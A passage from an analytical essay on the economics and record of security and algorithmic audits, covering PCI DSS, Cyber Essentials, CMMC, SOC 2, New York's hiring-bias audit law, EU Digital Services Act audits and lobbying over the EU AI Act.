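TRUSTe answered that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and tended to rate good companies as untrustworthy. It also said that some of the sites Edelman named had left the programme, and that one appeared on its list because of a database error. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, acknowledged that its tests did not match TRUSTe's rules, which set no limit on emails and did not mention spyware. So some of the sites SiteAdvisor rated untrustworthy may have deserved their seals under TRUSTe's rules. The seals would still have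 misled visitors, who took them as a general sign of decency.

BBBOnLine, a stricter seal that checked its applicants in detail, did better. Only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with the 7 expected from the average for other sites, though with so few cases the difference may be due to chance. But the seal failed commercially. Applicants faced delays, few sites joined, and BBBOnLine eventually closed the programme to newcomers.

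### A certified retailer is breached

In late 2013, criminals stole about 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target. They entered its network with a refrigeration contractor's login and put software on the tills that copied each card. Target's chief executive said that an assessor had certified the company under PCI DSS that September, two months before the theft began.

Card companies usually answer that a certificate describes one moment. In 2009, Visa removed the payment processor Heartland from its list of compliant companies after a breach, though Heartland had also passed its last assessment. A Visa executive said that investigators had never found a breached company to have been compliant when it was breached.

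That defence makes the standard almost impossible to fault. A large company has thousands of computers, and on most days at least one of them will lack an update or have an old account that someone should have closed. Investigators who search after a breach will nearly always find a lapse and can then say the company was not compliant. They could test the claim by searching equally hard at similar retailers that had not been breached. If those retailers had just as many lapses, falling short of the standard would not explain the breach at Target.

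### Five controls

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme, which began in 2014, requires much less. The IT company Knowall lists its five controls as patching, access management, firewalls, malware protection and secure configuration. Each blocks a common kind of attack, so a business owner can see what it is for. At the basic level, a company answers a questionnaire and a certification body marks it. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds technical tests by an assessor.

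The scheme's supporters rely mostly on a figure from the NCSC, the UK government's cyber security agency, that certified organisations are 92 per cent less likely than uncertified ones to make a claim on cyber insurance. In a speech on the scheme's tenth anniversary, published as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the responsible minister said the government could now prove that the scheme improved security.

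The figure does not prove that much. Companies that volunteer for a security certificate probably have careful managers and would have had fewer incidents anyway. The data also come from the provider of the free insurance that many organisations receive with the certificate. Firms that got a policy free may forget they have it and never claim, unlike firms that paid for one. An earlier version of the statistic, which CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) repeats, put the reduction at 80 per cent compared with uncertified holders of the same policy. That comparison is fairer, but it doesn't account for differences in how careful the two groups are.

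Still, selection alone could explain the whole difference only if certified organisations were already about twelve times less likely to make a claim before they applied. It seems more likely that the controls prevent some attacks, but fewer than the 92 per cent figure suggests.

The minister also said that organisations suffer fewer incidents through their suppliers when they require them to get the certificate. This is useful evidence because the suppliers did not volunteer for certification, although customers who require it may also take other precautions.

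The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* noted that the government was satisfied with the scheme even though cyberattacks were at record highs and just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate. With fewer than 1 per cent taking part, the scheme could hardly have changed the national number of attacks in either direction. The low take-up suggests that few organisations will buy even a short, cheap procedure when nobody requires it.

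### Procedural growth and retreat in American defence

The US Department of Defense chose to make certification compulsory. Since 2017 it had required contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified documents to follow 110 security requirements, but it mostly took their word for it. In 2019 its inspector general visited nine contractors and found basic failures, such as weak passwords. That year the department started the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) so that outside assessors would check contractors' compliance.

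The first version, published in 2020, had five levels and 171 practices. A contractor with sensitive documents needed level 3, which added 20 practices to the original 110. The contractor also needed a written policy, documented practices and a plan with resources for each of 17 areas of security. No document would stop an intruder by itself, but a contractor could need 51 of them.

Contractors protested, and in November 2021 the department cut the five levels to three. It dropped the 20 extra practices and the separate documentation requirements, and it let companies at the lowest level assess themselves. SecurityMetrics' *CMMC Basics* lists 15, 110 and more than 130 practices for the present levels.

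Reducing the number of levels did not lower the official cost estimates. In 2020 the department expected a level 3 assessment to cost a small company about $51,000. It later estimated that the equivalent assessment in the simpler scheme, now level 2, would cost about $105,000 over three years. The two figures probably don't count the same items, so the true cost may not have doubled. Neither includes the cost of the security measures themselves, because contractors were already supposed to have them.

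Outside assessors were also scarce. The department expected about 35 per cent of the defence industry to need a third-party assessment every three years, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). GovEvents' *Tracking the Rollout of CMMC* counted fewer than 100 assessment firms for as many as 70,000 contractors. With 70,000 contractors, each firm would have had to average more than 700 assessments in three years, or nearly one every working day. About six months before the deadline, Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification* warned contractors to book early, though Infonaligy sells compliance services and had an interest in saying so. The shortage lets assessors charge more and tempts them to hurry. It also makes opinion shopping harder, because a client who needs a certificate by November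 can't risk turning an assessor down.

The department suspended the requirement for third-party assessment on 13 July 2026, four months before it was due to start. Contractors must still follow the 110 requirements and assess themselves, and the government will inspect some of them. According to the summary in BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension*, the official memorandums blamed prohibitive costs and bureaucracy, and said that small businesses were leaving defence work. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) mentions an estimate of more than $7 billion for small businesses' compliance costs.

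A task force then asked for comments and received more than 1,100 responses. Over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), but these came from contractors who would have had to pay for the assessments. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the scheme should depend less on assessments at a single point in time. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that by late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the scheme's problems.

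CMMC was a clear case of procedural growth at the start, when officials added documents and practices to a list that contractors were already failing to follow. It is a poor guide to whether third-party checks are worth their cost, because the department stopped them before they became compulsory, citing cost rather than any finding that certified contractors were no safer. The department again relies largely on self-assessment, which the inspector general had found inadequate. Contractors now risk prosecution for false statements, which should make some of them more careful.

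BDO, which sells CMMC services, advised its clients not to pause their preparations. It also told them to aim for real protection rather than "administrative checklists that do not reduce risk". This second piece of advice conflicts with the idea that compliance firms always defend procedure, although BDO had little to lose by agreeing with a customer that had just said the same thing.

### When software makes evidence cheap

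The market for SOC 2 reports has instead moved towards less work. Accountants used to ask clients for dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. Compliance software now collects the same evidence automatically from the client's systems, which saves hours without weakening the check. Accountants could spend those hours on harder questions, such as whether the client's controls suit its risks.

Many clients don't want that. They need a report because a contract requires one, and some software companies promise one in weeks or even hours. Most of these companies aren't allowed to sign reports, so they refer clients to accounting firms, often small ones. Some of the marketing mentions thousands of reports a year. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman told the Journal of Accountancy that such reports were "all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". O'Brien's firm competes with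 the cheap ones, and the journal belongs to the accountants' professional body, so both have reason to defend slower and more expensive work.

Referrals also weaken the gatekeeper's usual reason to stay honest, which is that it can survive losing any one client. An auditor that gets all its clients from one software company could lose its source of clients by displeasing that company, which wants every client to get its report quickly. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns of contracts that let the software company set the audit fee and deadline, or sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client. It also warns accountants against advertisements that promise a "100% pass rate".

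The allegations against Delve, an American start-up that sold this kind of software, go much further. In 2026 an anonymous author who claimed to be a former client accused it of producing fake compliance reports and using "US-based auditors" that were fronts for dubious certification firms abroad. Delve's founders denied this and called the posts a smear campaign based on fabricated claims and selected screenshots, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, and several customers said they were moving to competitors. Delve attributed the similarities between its reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. The allegations remain unproven, and the reactions of Y Combinator and customers are not proof of fraud.

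Templates could plausibly explain similar wording, but not identical tests at companies with different risks. Accounting firms in the United States undergo peer review, in which accountants from other firms inspect their work. In May 2026, the accountants' professional body issued guidance telling reviewers who suspect a problem to compare several SOC 2 engagements, often about five. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are the same for every client, the work does not meet professional standards, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. This comparison takes little effort and can catch copying, but it would not catch an auditor who wrote a different but inaccurate report for each client, because the reviewers don't retest the clients' systems.

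Like Ferrand's auditor, any auditor paid a fixed price earns more per hour by finishing sooner, and automation has made very short reviews possible. Reviews under the first version of CMMC were long because officials prescribed the steps, whereas SOC 2 clients can choose an auditor who offers a shorter review.

### Paid to break in

Penetration testers attack a computer system with its owner's permission and report how they got in. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that Ferrand's employees need a code from their phones to log in, while a penetration tester might call the help desk, pretend to be a sales manager who has lost a phone, and persuade someone to turn off the requirement.

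The two kinds of check gave very different results at Target. The assessor had certified the company a few months before it brought in testers from Verizon, soon after the theft. The journalist Brian Krebs, who obtained the testers' confidential report, wrote in 2015 that they had reached the tills in one shop through a deli scale in another, and had cracked 86 per cent of the staff passwords they collected. The testers had the advantage of knowing that a break-in had just succeeded, but a determined criminal could have gained all the access they needed.

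When a penetration test finds a weakness, the buyer can verify it, because the tester can produce a file that should have been out of reach. That removes much of the difficulty of buying a credence good. A clean result is as hard to judge as any audit, because it could mean that the system is secure or that the tester is poor. The client also decides which systems the tester may attack. If Ferrand excludes its oldest server, the report will omit that server's flaws.

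A client that commissions a penetration test for its own use wants to learn about faults before a criminal finds them, so the tester gains nothing from leniency. The tester can gain from leniency when the client needs the report to satisfy somebody else. PCI DSS already required an annual penetration test in 2013, so Target should have had one before its assessor certified it. Requiring a penetration test evidently doesn't ensure that someone does it well or acts on the result.

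Checklists also cover things that testers may miss. A tester with a week may find one way into Ferrand's systems, use it, and never learn that Ferrand has no working backups. The five controls of Cyber Essentials are also a checklist, and the insurance data, though flawed, suggest that the controls help.

Companies have learned to give penetration testers the access they need to confidential systems. Brundage and colleagues mention these testers, along with financial auditors and product-testing laboratories, as outsiders with whom companies routinely share sensitive information on controlled terms. A frontier developer that refuses auditors access to protect its secrets would therefore have to explain why such terms could not work for its models.

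## What have legally required audits of algorithms produced so far?

New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023, and the European Union has required yearly audits of the largest online platforms since August 2023. In both places, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor but must publish the report, so outsiders can see what the auditor did.

### What New York measures

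Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. Each year an independent auditor must compare how the tool treats men and women, people of different races and ethnicities, and combinations such as Hispanic women. The employer must post the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool.

The main figure is the impact ratio, which is the percentage of a group that the tool selects divided by the percentage it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. Suppose a New York employer uses Ferrand's résumé ranker to choose whom to interview from 600 men and 400 women. It picks 240 of the men (40 per cent) and 120 of the women (30 per cent), so the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and justifies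 a closer look. Picking eight more women would bring the ratio up to 0.8.

An employer may publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the software, because Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The ratio also doesn't show whether the software picks good candidates, since software that chose applicants at random would score close to 1 for every large group. Unlike a test with paired résumés, the ratio doesn't compare equally qualified people, so 0.75 could reflect bias or a real difference between the applicants. Auditors don't have to look at age or disability, and they may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

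The rules also let employers that use the same vendor's software pool their data, which can hide opposite biases. Suppose the software picks 250 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women at a bank, and 150 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women at a hospital. The impact ratio is 0.6 for women at the bank and 0.6 for men at the hospital. In the pooled data the ratio is 1, which means parity, because the software picked 400 of 1,000 people of each sex.

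Eticas, an audit firm, has built software that automates the city's tests. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe problems they met, including the reliability of the data and the choice of demographic groups and metrics. Eticas also sells a broader bias audit, so it would gain if other cities required more. But the city's tests are hardly excessive, since software can largely run them. The auditor has to make the harder choices. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't settle how an auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

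### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 for audit reports and notices to applicants. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might, and found 18 reports and 13 notices.

This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have sent their notices by email or put the report on a page that the students never reached. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same ranking from Ferrand, and only one would need an audit because it gave the ranking more weight than any other factor.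 Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

The published results looked remarkably good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors were less positive in *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion study for which Groves and colleagues, some of them at the Ada Lovelace Institute, interviewed people working under the law. Wright and colleagues report that these auditors thought many, if not most, of the tools on the market violated the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The claim about violations needs some caution because auditors benefit from the belief that untested tools are biased, but they had less reason to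 invent clients who hid reports. One employer took down a report with low ratios before the students began their search, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

An employer has good reason to hide a bad result. The city can fine it at most $1,500 a day per violation, or about $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a larger sum in a discrimination case. Because employers choose which reports to publish, the public record would be too favourable even if every auditor were honest.

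### Checking the regulator

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city's consumer agency had found one problem across 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations. The agency also handled complaints inconsistently and seldom looked for violations itself. It promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

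The Comptroller's review rechecked the regulator's work. It didn't recalculate the auditors' ratios from the original data, so it can't show whether auditors were lenient. The law's main failings are that it measures little, lets employers decide whether it applies to them, and relies on an agency that overlooked most of the apparent violations.

In New York, the closest thing to growth in audit procedures comes from auditors who do more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practising auditors, proposes checking a hiring tool against fixed criteria that also cover how the company governs the tool and assesses its risks. These additions may well be useful, since the impact ratio misses so much. They also give auditors more work, and nobody has shown that they reduce bias.

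### The European rules

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as YouTube, TikTok and Booking.com. At least once a year, each must pay an independent organisation to check whether it has met its duties under the act. Some duties are specific, such as telling people who report illegal content what the platform decided. Others are very broad, especially the duty in Articles 34 and 35 to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to elections, fundamental rights and public health.

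Auditors can give three opinions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. For either of the last two, the auditor must recommend how to comply and by when, and the platform must either follow the advice or explain why not. A single failed duty normally makes the overall opinion negative. Some reports use softer labels. For example, Google (2025) published an audit of its app store, Google Play, in which "negative – except for" also appears as "partial compliance".

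An auditor must not sell the platform other services related to the audit in the 12 months before or after it. The fee can't depend on the result, and an auditor can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. However, the firm that audits the platform's accounts may also do this audit.

### Why the work went to established firms

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). Before any of the audit reports appeared, *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) argued that the rules would favour such firms.

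Terzis and colleagues also questioned auditors' independence, doubting that a firm which audited a platform's accounts would readily publish a negative report on the platform's recommender system, the software that chooses which posts or videos a user sees. The first draft of the detailed rules did not include the sentence that lets financial auditors take on DSA audits. EY, which audited the accounts of Meta and of Google's parent company, soon became the DSA auditor of Facebook, Instagram and YouTube.

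The standard of proof also suits accountants, because auditors must give "reasonable assurance", a term from financial auditing with no firm definition. Auditors must also have proven expertise in risk management. A university group with an experiment for detecting harmful recommendations would find it hard to present its results as reasonable assurance. It could subcontract for a large firm, but it would then depend on that firm for its next job and might hesitate to press an unwelcome finding. Terzis and colleagues expected these audits to become another standard product of the big firms, with little room for researchers or civil society.

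They also criticised the rule on benchmarks, the standards used to decide whether a platform has complied. Platforms propose their own benchmarks, and if an auditor thinks one is poor, the rules steer the auditor towards a "positive with comments" opinion rather than a negative one. Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* notes that many platforms and audit firms had asked for the criteria to follow the platforms' benchmarks. Platforms might then choose auditors who accept undemanding benchmarks.

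The prediction about who would win the work was right, but the rules may not have been the cause. A global platform needs an auditor that can check dozens of duties quickly, and few small organisations have enough staff to do that. Not every large firm wanted the most demanding version of the job, either. Forvis Mazars, another audit firm, had recommended a lower level of assurance for the first year, although it also suggested auditing the platforms' replies to their auditors.

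### Strict on deadlines, mild on risks

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG conducts these audits, so it has an interest in showing that the system works.

| Audit result | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Duties judged positive | 72% | 79% |
| Duties judged positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Duties judged negative | 11% | 6% |
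| Platforms with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

The first three rows add up to 100 per cent because they leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. The figures therefore look better when an auditor withholds an opinion that would probably have been negative. Four more platforms joined in 2025, which also makes the two years harder to compare.

Still, in 2025 these auditors judged 43 per cent of platforms negatively on telling people promptly what had happened to their reports of illegal content, and how to appeal. They judged 5 per cent negatively on the duty to identify systemic risks and 9 per cent on the duty to reduce them. An auditor can use timestamps to check whether a notification was late, but must use judgement to decide whether a platform has done enough to protect elections. On such questions, auditors mostly judged in the platform's favour or gave no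 judgement.

Albert read all 19 first-round reports and found that most auditors had checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks, rather than whether its assessment was right. Their recommendations also focused on process. For example, platforms must assess the risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact. Three auditors advised their clients to write clearer policies on when to do this, but didn't say whether a particular launch should already have triggered an assessment. KPMG found the same pattern a year later in audits of manipulative design, where auditors frequently asked for more documentation of policies and controls.

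This is the best evidence in either regime that procedures are growing, since each new policy gives the next auditor another document to check. The policies may be useful, because someone at the platform has to know when a new feature needs review. But an auditor can recommend writing a policy without taking a view on the feature itself.

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) describes the reports as very repetitive and hundreds of pages long. A third round appeared in late November 2026, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) calls the documents "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Scott and Jahangir built an AI search tool to help readers get through them. However, a report's length doesn't show how many hours the audit took or what the firm charged, and a firm can copy the same paragraph into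 forty pages with almost no effort.

Part of the growth comes from the EU itself. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* lists a code of conduct on disinformation and new rules on researchers' access to data among the additions to the third round. The European Commission also classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, and the chatbot has until the end of December to meet the law's extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

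### Audits of algorithms that leave out the algorithm

Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Doing Audits Right?* that the detailed rules define a test broadly enough to include experiments on a platform's algorithms. Auditors have to run such tests only when they have "reasonable doubts" about compliance. EY stated in its YouTube report that it gave no opinion or assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms. Holznagel found similar statements from KPMG and Deloitte and regards them as a surrender. An auditor can hardly judge the risks of a recommender system without examining how it behaves, though the firms might answer that the law requires them to judge whether a platform has complied, not whether its algorithm is sound.

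EY also agreed in its contract with Meta not to give opinions on what the law means. Meta defined the ambiguous terms, and EY checked Meta against those definitions. For example, a platform may not show a user advertisements that draw on the user's personal data if it knows with "reasonable certainty" that the user is a child. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Checkbox* that in the Facebook audit this meant the age the user had stated, so a 14-year-old who claims to be 25 counts as an adult.

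Solarova and colleagues compared the first audits of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok on three duties that involve algorithms. EY wrote that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" how YouTube tells children from adults, but gave no method or error rate. KPMG admitted that it lacked the evidence to say whether TikTok's controls had changed users' recommendations throughout the year. YouTube received a positive conclusion and TikTok a negative one. If that pattern is general, an auditor helps its client by not mentioning the limits of its tests. Four reports by two firms are too few to establish this, and the researchers saw only the public versions, which may omit technical details.

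They suggest creating artificial users, some that behave like children and some like adults, and recording what the platform shows them. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) had already proposed choosing specific scenarios of harm and measuring each one. Such experiments would test for the harms the law is meant to prevent, though small choices, such as how long each artificial user stays logged in, can change the result. Checking platforms' figures is also difficult. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) examined the audits of nineteen platforms and search engines and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data.

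### X replaces its auditor

Auditors often gave no opinion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. EY left 14 provisions out of its Facebook audit, explaining that the Commission might hold evidence EY had not seen. An industry group that includes the large firms had advised this approach. Albert suspects the firms feared liability if the Commission later disagreed with them. Holznagel finds no basis for the practice in Article 37.

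FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, gave opinions anyway. It was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risks, partly because X could not produce a risk assessment that it said it had made. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation. It then hired BDO, which belongs to the industry group and withheld its opinion on matters under investigation. According to KPMG, X received nothing worse than "positive with comments" on any individual duty in 2025.

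This looks like opinion shopping, but it is only one case, X may have had other reasons, and the act doesn't require a platform to keep its auditor. Only X and AliExpress changed auditors among the 19 platforms in both rounds, so at least 14 kept a firm that had given them a negative overall opinion. That is far fewer departures than the theory of leniency predicts. Wikipedia also kept its auditor, and went from being the only platform without a negative conclusion in 2024 to having the highest share of them in 2025. The jump is partly a counting effect, because its auditor judged whole articles of the law at once. Platforms seem to tolerate criticism of late notifications. X replaced its auditor after a negative opinion on systemic risk, and is the only test so far of how a client reacts to one.

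The European audits therefore show some of both distortions. Auditors asked for more documents and were lenient on the broadest duties. But the law's vagueness and the Commission's failure to object when auditors withheld opinions both explain much of this.

### Audit-washing, and whether audits crowd out stronger rules

In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned of "audit-washing," a term modeled on greenwashing for using a weak or ill-defined audit to give false assurance that a company follows the law or accepted norms. They argued that a useful audit requirement must specify who does the audit, what it covers, why, and by what method. New York specified the calculation but set few qualifications for the auditor, while the EU set qualifications but left much of the method to auditors and platforms.

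Audit-washing works only if an audit reassures someone. In New York, employers seem to have hidden bad audits more than they advertised good ones, and trained students could hardly find the reports. In Europe, more than four-fifths of platforms received a negative overall opinion, which is unlikely to reassure anyone. The danger is greater with narrower claims, because a reader who learns that YouTube's auditor approved the controls on its recommender system may not notice that the same report gives no assurance about the algorithms.

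The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objects to audits more fundamentally in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023). It argues that audits direct attention to technical faults a company can correct, such as a gap in selection rates, and away from whether the company should use the system at all. It adds that audits can give the technology industry more power over its own oversight, while lawmakers neglect stronger remedies such as bans and strict limits on the use of data. This criticism applies to Local Law 144, because an employer whose software has an impact ratio of 0.4 can publish the figure and keep using the software.

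It is harder to show that the audit requirement displaced a stronger rule, because nobody knows whether New York would otherwise have banned hiring software. Audits and firm rules can also work together. Wright and colleagues suggest a legal minimum for the impact ratio, which someone would then have to measure. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 under the Digital Services Act, which also requires audits. A ban on hiring software would also send applicants back to human recruiters, who may be more biased and whose selection rates are not audited under New York's law.

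Even severe critics of these audits see some value in them. Wright and colleagues think the New York law's main benefit may be that it makes employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. Holznagel points out that the European reports disclosed benchmarks that platforms had kept private. Facebook, for instance, treated users as frequent offenders only after seven violations in a year, and the first penalty was a 24-hour block. EY didn't question that threshold in its report, but regulators and campaigners can now question it themselves.

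## Do sellers of AI assurance help to write the rules that create their market?

New York's hiring law and the Digital Services Act both require some companies to buy audits. Firms that sell assurance therefore have good reason to tell lawmakers what to require, and they often do so in public. The EU AI Act offers the best chance to see how lawmakers responded, because testing and certification bodies published their demands and anyone can compare them with the final text.

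### Who has to hire an outside assessor

The act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems. Before selling one, the maker has to complete a conformity assessment, the EU procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. The maker does this itself for some systems, but for others it must pay a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated for the work.

Annex III of the act lists sensitive uses of AI, such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act, confirms that biometrics is the only use on this list that currently involves notified bodies. Even a biometrics company can assess itself if it follows harmonised standards, the technical standards that European committees write at the Commission's request. Ferrand's résumé ranker is a recruitment tool, so Ferrand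 would assess it alone and sign a declaration.

Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The maker follows the procedure in the product's law, so a notified body that examines a medical scanner would also examine the AI that analyses its images. Some product laws let a maker do without a notified body if it follows harmonised standards. A maker that adds AI to the product keeps that option only if it also follows harmonised standards, or the Commission's own specifications, for all the AI Act's requirements. Until those standards or specifications exist, more makers will need a notified body.

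Most of the harmonised standards are still missing. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the committees missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, by the time of the update. The delay was one of the EU's reasons for the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and which took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I. No maker has yet had to put a high-risk system through the procedure, so the market that notified bodies were preparing for hasn't opened.

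### What the testing bodies asked for

Germany's TÜV companies inspect cars, lifts and factory equipment, and their association, TÜV-Verband, wanted a much larger role in AI. In *Empfehlungen zu den AI Act-Trilogverhandlungen* (2023), it rejected self-assessment for Annex III systems and asked lawmakers to require that notified bodies certify every high-risk system. It argued that only an independent check could exclude the maker's conflict of interest, but didn't discuss the certifier's own conflict when the maker pays its fee.

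The association also wanted outside assessment of the most critical foundation models, the large models on which companies build other products. It conceded that nobody yet had comprehensive tools for testing these models, but pointed out that this included the developers. It suggested using public money to help small companies pay for compliance. Some of that money would have gone to the association's own members as fees.

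Under this plan, Ferrand would have needed a certificate, and a new one at least every four years. Lawmakers rejected the proposal, which would have created more business than any of the others, and kept self-assessment for everything in Annex III except biometrics.

Some of the association's other requests would have reduced procedure. It wanted makers to be allowed to include the AI Act's requirements in their existing quality management system, so that each product would need only one system.

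BSI, which is also a notified body for medical devices, published its own requests on the Omnibus (BSI, 2026). The table compares the main ones with the final law.

| What BSI wanted | What the final law says |
|---|---|
| Notified bodies should still be able to test the data behind AI in regulated products | They can; the Commission had proposed to remove this |
| Fixed dates for the high-risk rules, whether or not standards are ready | Fixed dates |
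| No change to the list of product laws in Annex I | Machinery now comes mainly under its own law; the other product laws stay where they were |
| An easier route to approval under the AI Act for existing notified bodies, with flexible timing | A single application where the product law allows it, with a deadline of 28 January 2028 |
| Third-party assessment as "a core part" of overseeing general-purpose AI | The Commission is responsible for assessing the systems it supervises, where the act requires an outside check |

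There is a good technical reason for the first request, because gaps in training data can cause faults that a reading of policies would never reveal. BSI warned that bias might otherwise go undetected. BSI would also charge for the work. In the fourth request, BSI wanted less procedure when it was itself being examined, which resembles the audit firm RSM's complaint about its inspectors. Still, BSI acknowledged that the authorities had approved medical-device assessors for their knowledge of devices, not of AI, and that the assessors would have to prove the new skills.

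In March 2026 TÜV-Verband, the testing company DEKRA and seven other organisations signed an open letter, *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung* (2026), against moving high-risk products out of the AI Act's main rules. They argued that the move would force the EU to write AI requirements again for each type of product, creating more bureaucracy. The signatories also included the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and the think tank The Future Society, neither of which certifies products. Their support makes it harder to treat the letter as a trade demand, although its position suited the testing and certification industry.

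Germany's lobby register shows that testing bodies openly pursued their own interest. TÜV-Verband's entry, *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), gives its aim as an assessment "im Sinne der Prüfstellen" (in the interests of testing bodies). The association sent a paper to members of the Bundestag and the Chancellery in February, and the open letter to members and several ministries in March. DEKRA (2026) and TÜV Rheinland (2026) registered under the same title, and TÜV Rheinland's entry repeats a sentence about what TÜV-Verband wants. This lobbying is legal and declared, and TÜV-Verband also said that simplification must not reduce protection for consumers, safety or fundamental rights.

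Not every testing body resisted the cuts. Team-NB (2025), which represents notified bodies for medical devices, welcomed the Commission's plan to lower administrative costs. It also supported the principle that a specific rule should take precedence over a general one, which would avoid regulating the same thing twice. Its members already have clients that medical-device law requires to hire a notified body, and they would keep those clients.

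### AI companies asked for less and got much of it

Companies that build AI lobbied in the other direction. The technology trade body DIGITALEUROPE says in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that it had led industry's calls to simplify the act since early 2025. In its *Digital simplification package* (2025), it objected to laying general AI rules over existing product laws and wanted to delay some of the AI rules until the Commission had updated those laws.

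The Commission's proposal included changes that AI companies had requested. In *Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies*, the European AI Forum welcomed the inclusion of many changes it had called for, including later deadlines and easier registration. The German AI association, KIBV (2026), acknowledged several of the changes as "meaningful steps", including a conditional start date for the high-risk rules. Lobbyists like to show members that their subscriptions are worthwhile, so the Forum may be exaggerating its influence.

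Still, the final law moved mostly toward their position. Besides the postponement and the change for machinery, the European Union narrowed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. AI that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient no longer counts as one unless its failure would endanger someone. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept it. Each of these changes delays or reduces the work that assessors can sell.

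In *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), the law firm Paul, Weiss compares the proposal with the final text and concludes that the changes were more limited than some businesses had hoped.

A similar dispute took place over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, wanted the EU's code of practice to require outside assessment before release unless a developer had searched for four weeks and found nobody qualified. They reported "mounting opposition from industry representatives". Both work for policy institutes, not audit firms, so the demand for compulsory assessment doesn't come only from people who would be paid to do it, though they counted a larger assurance market among the benefits.

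### Who writes the standards

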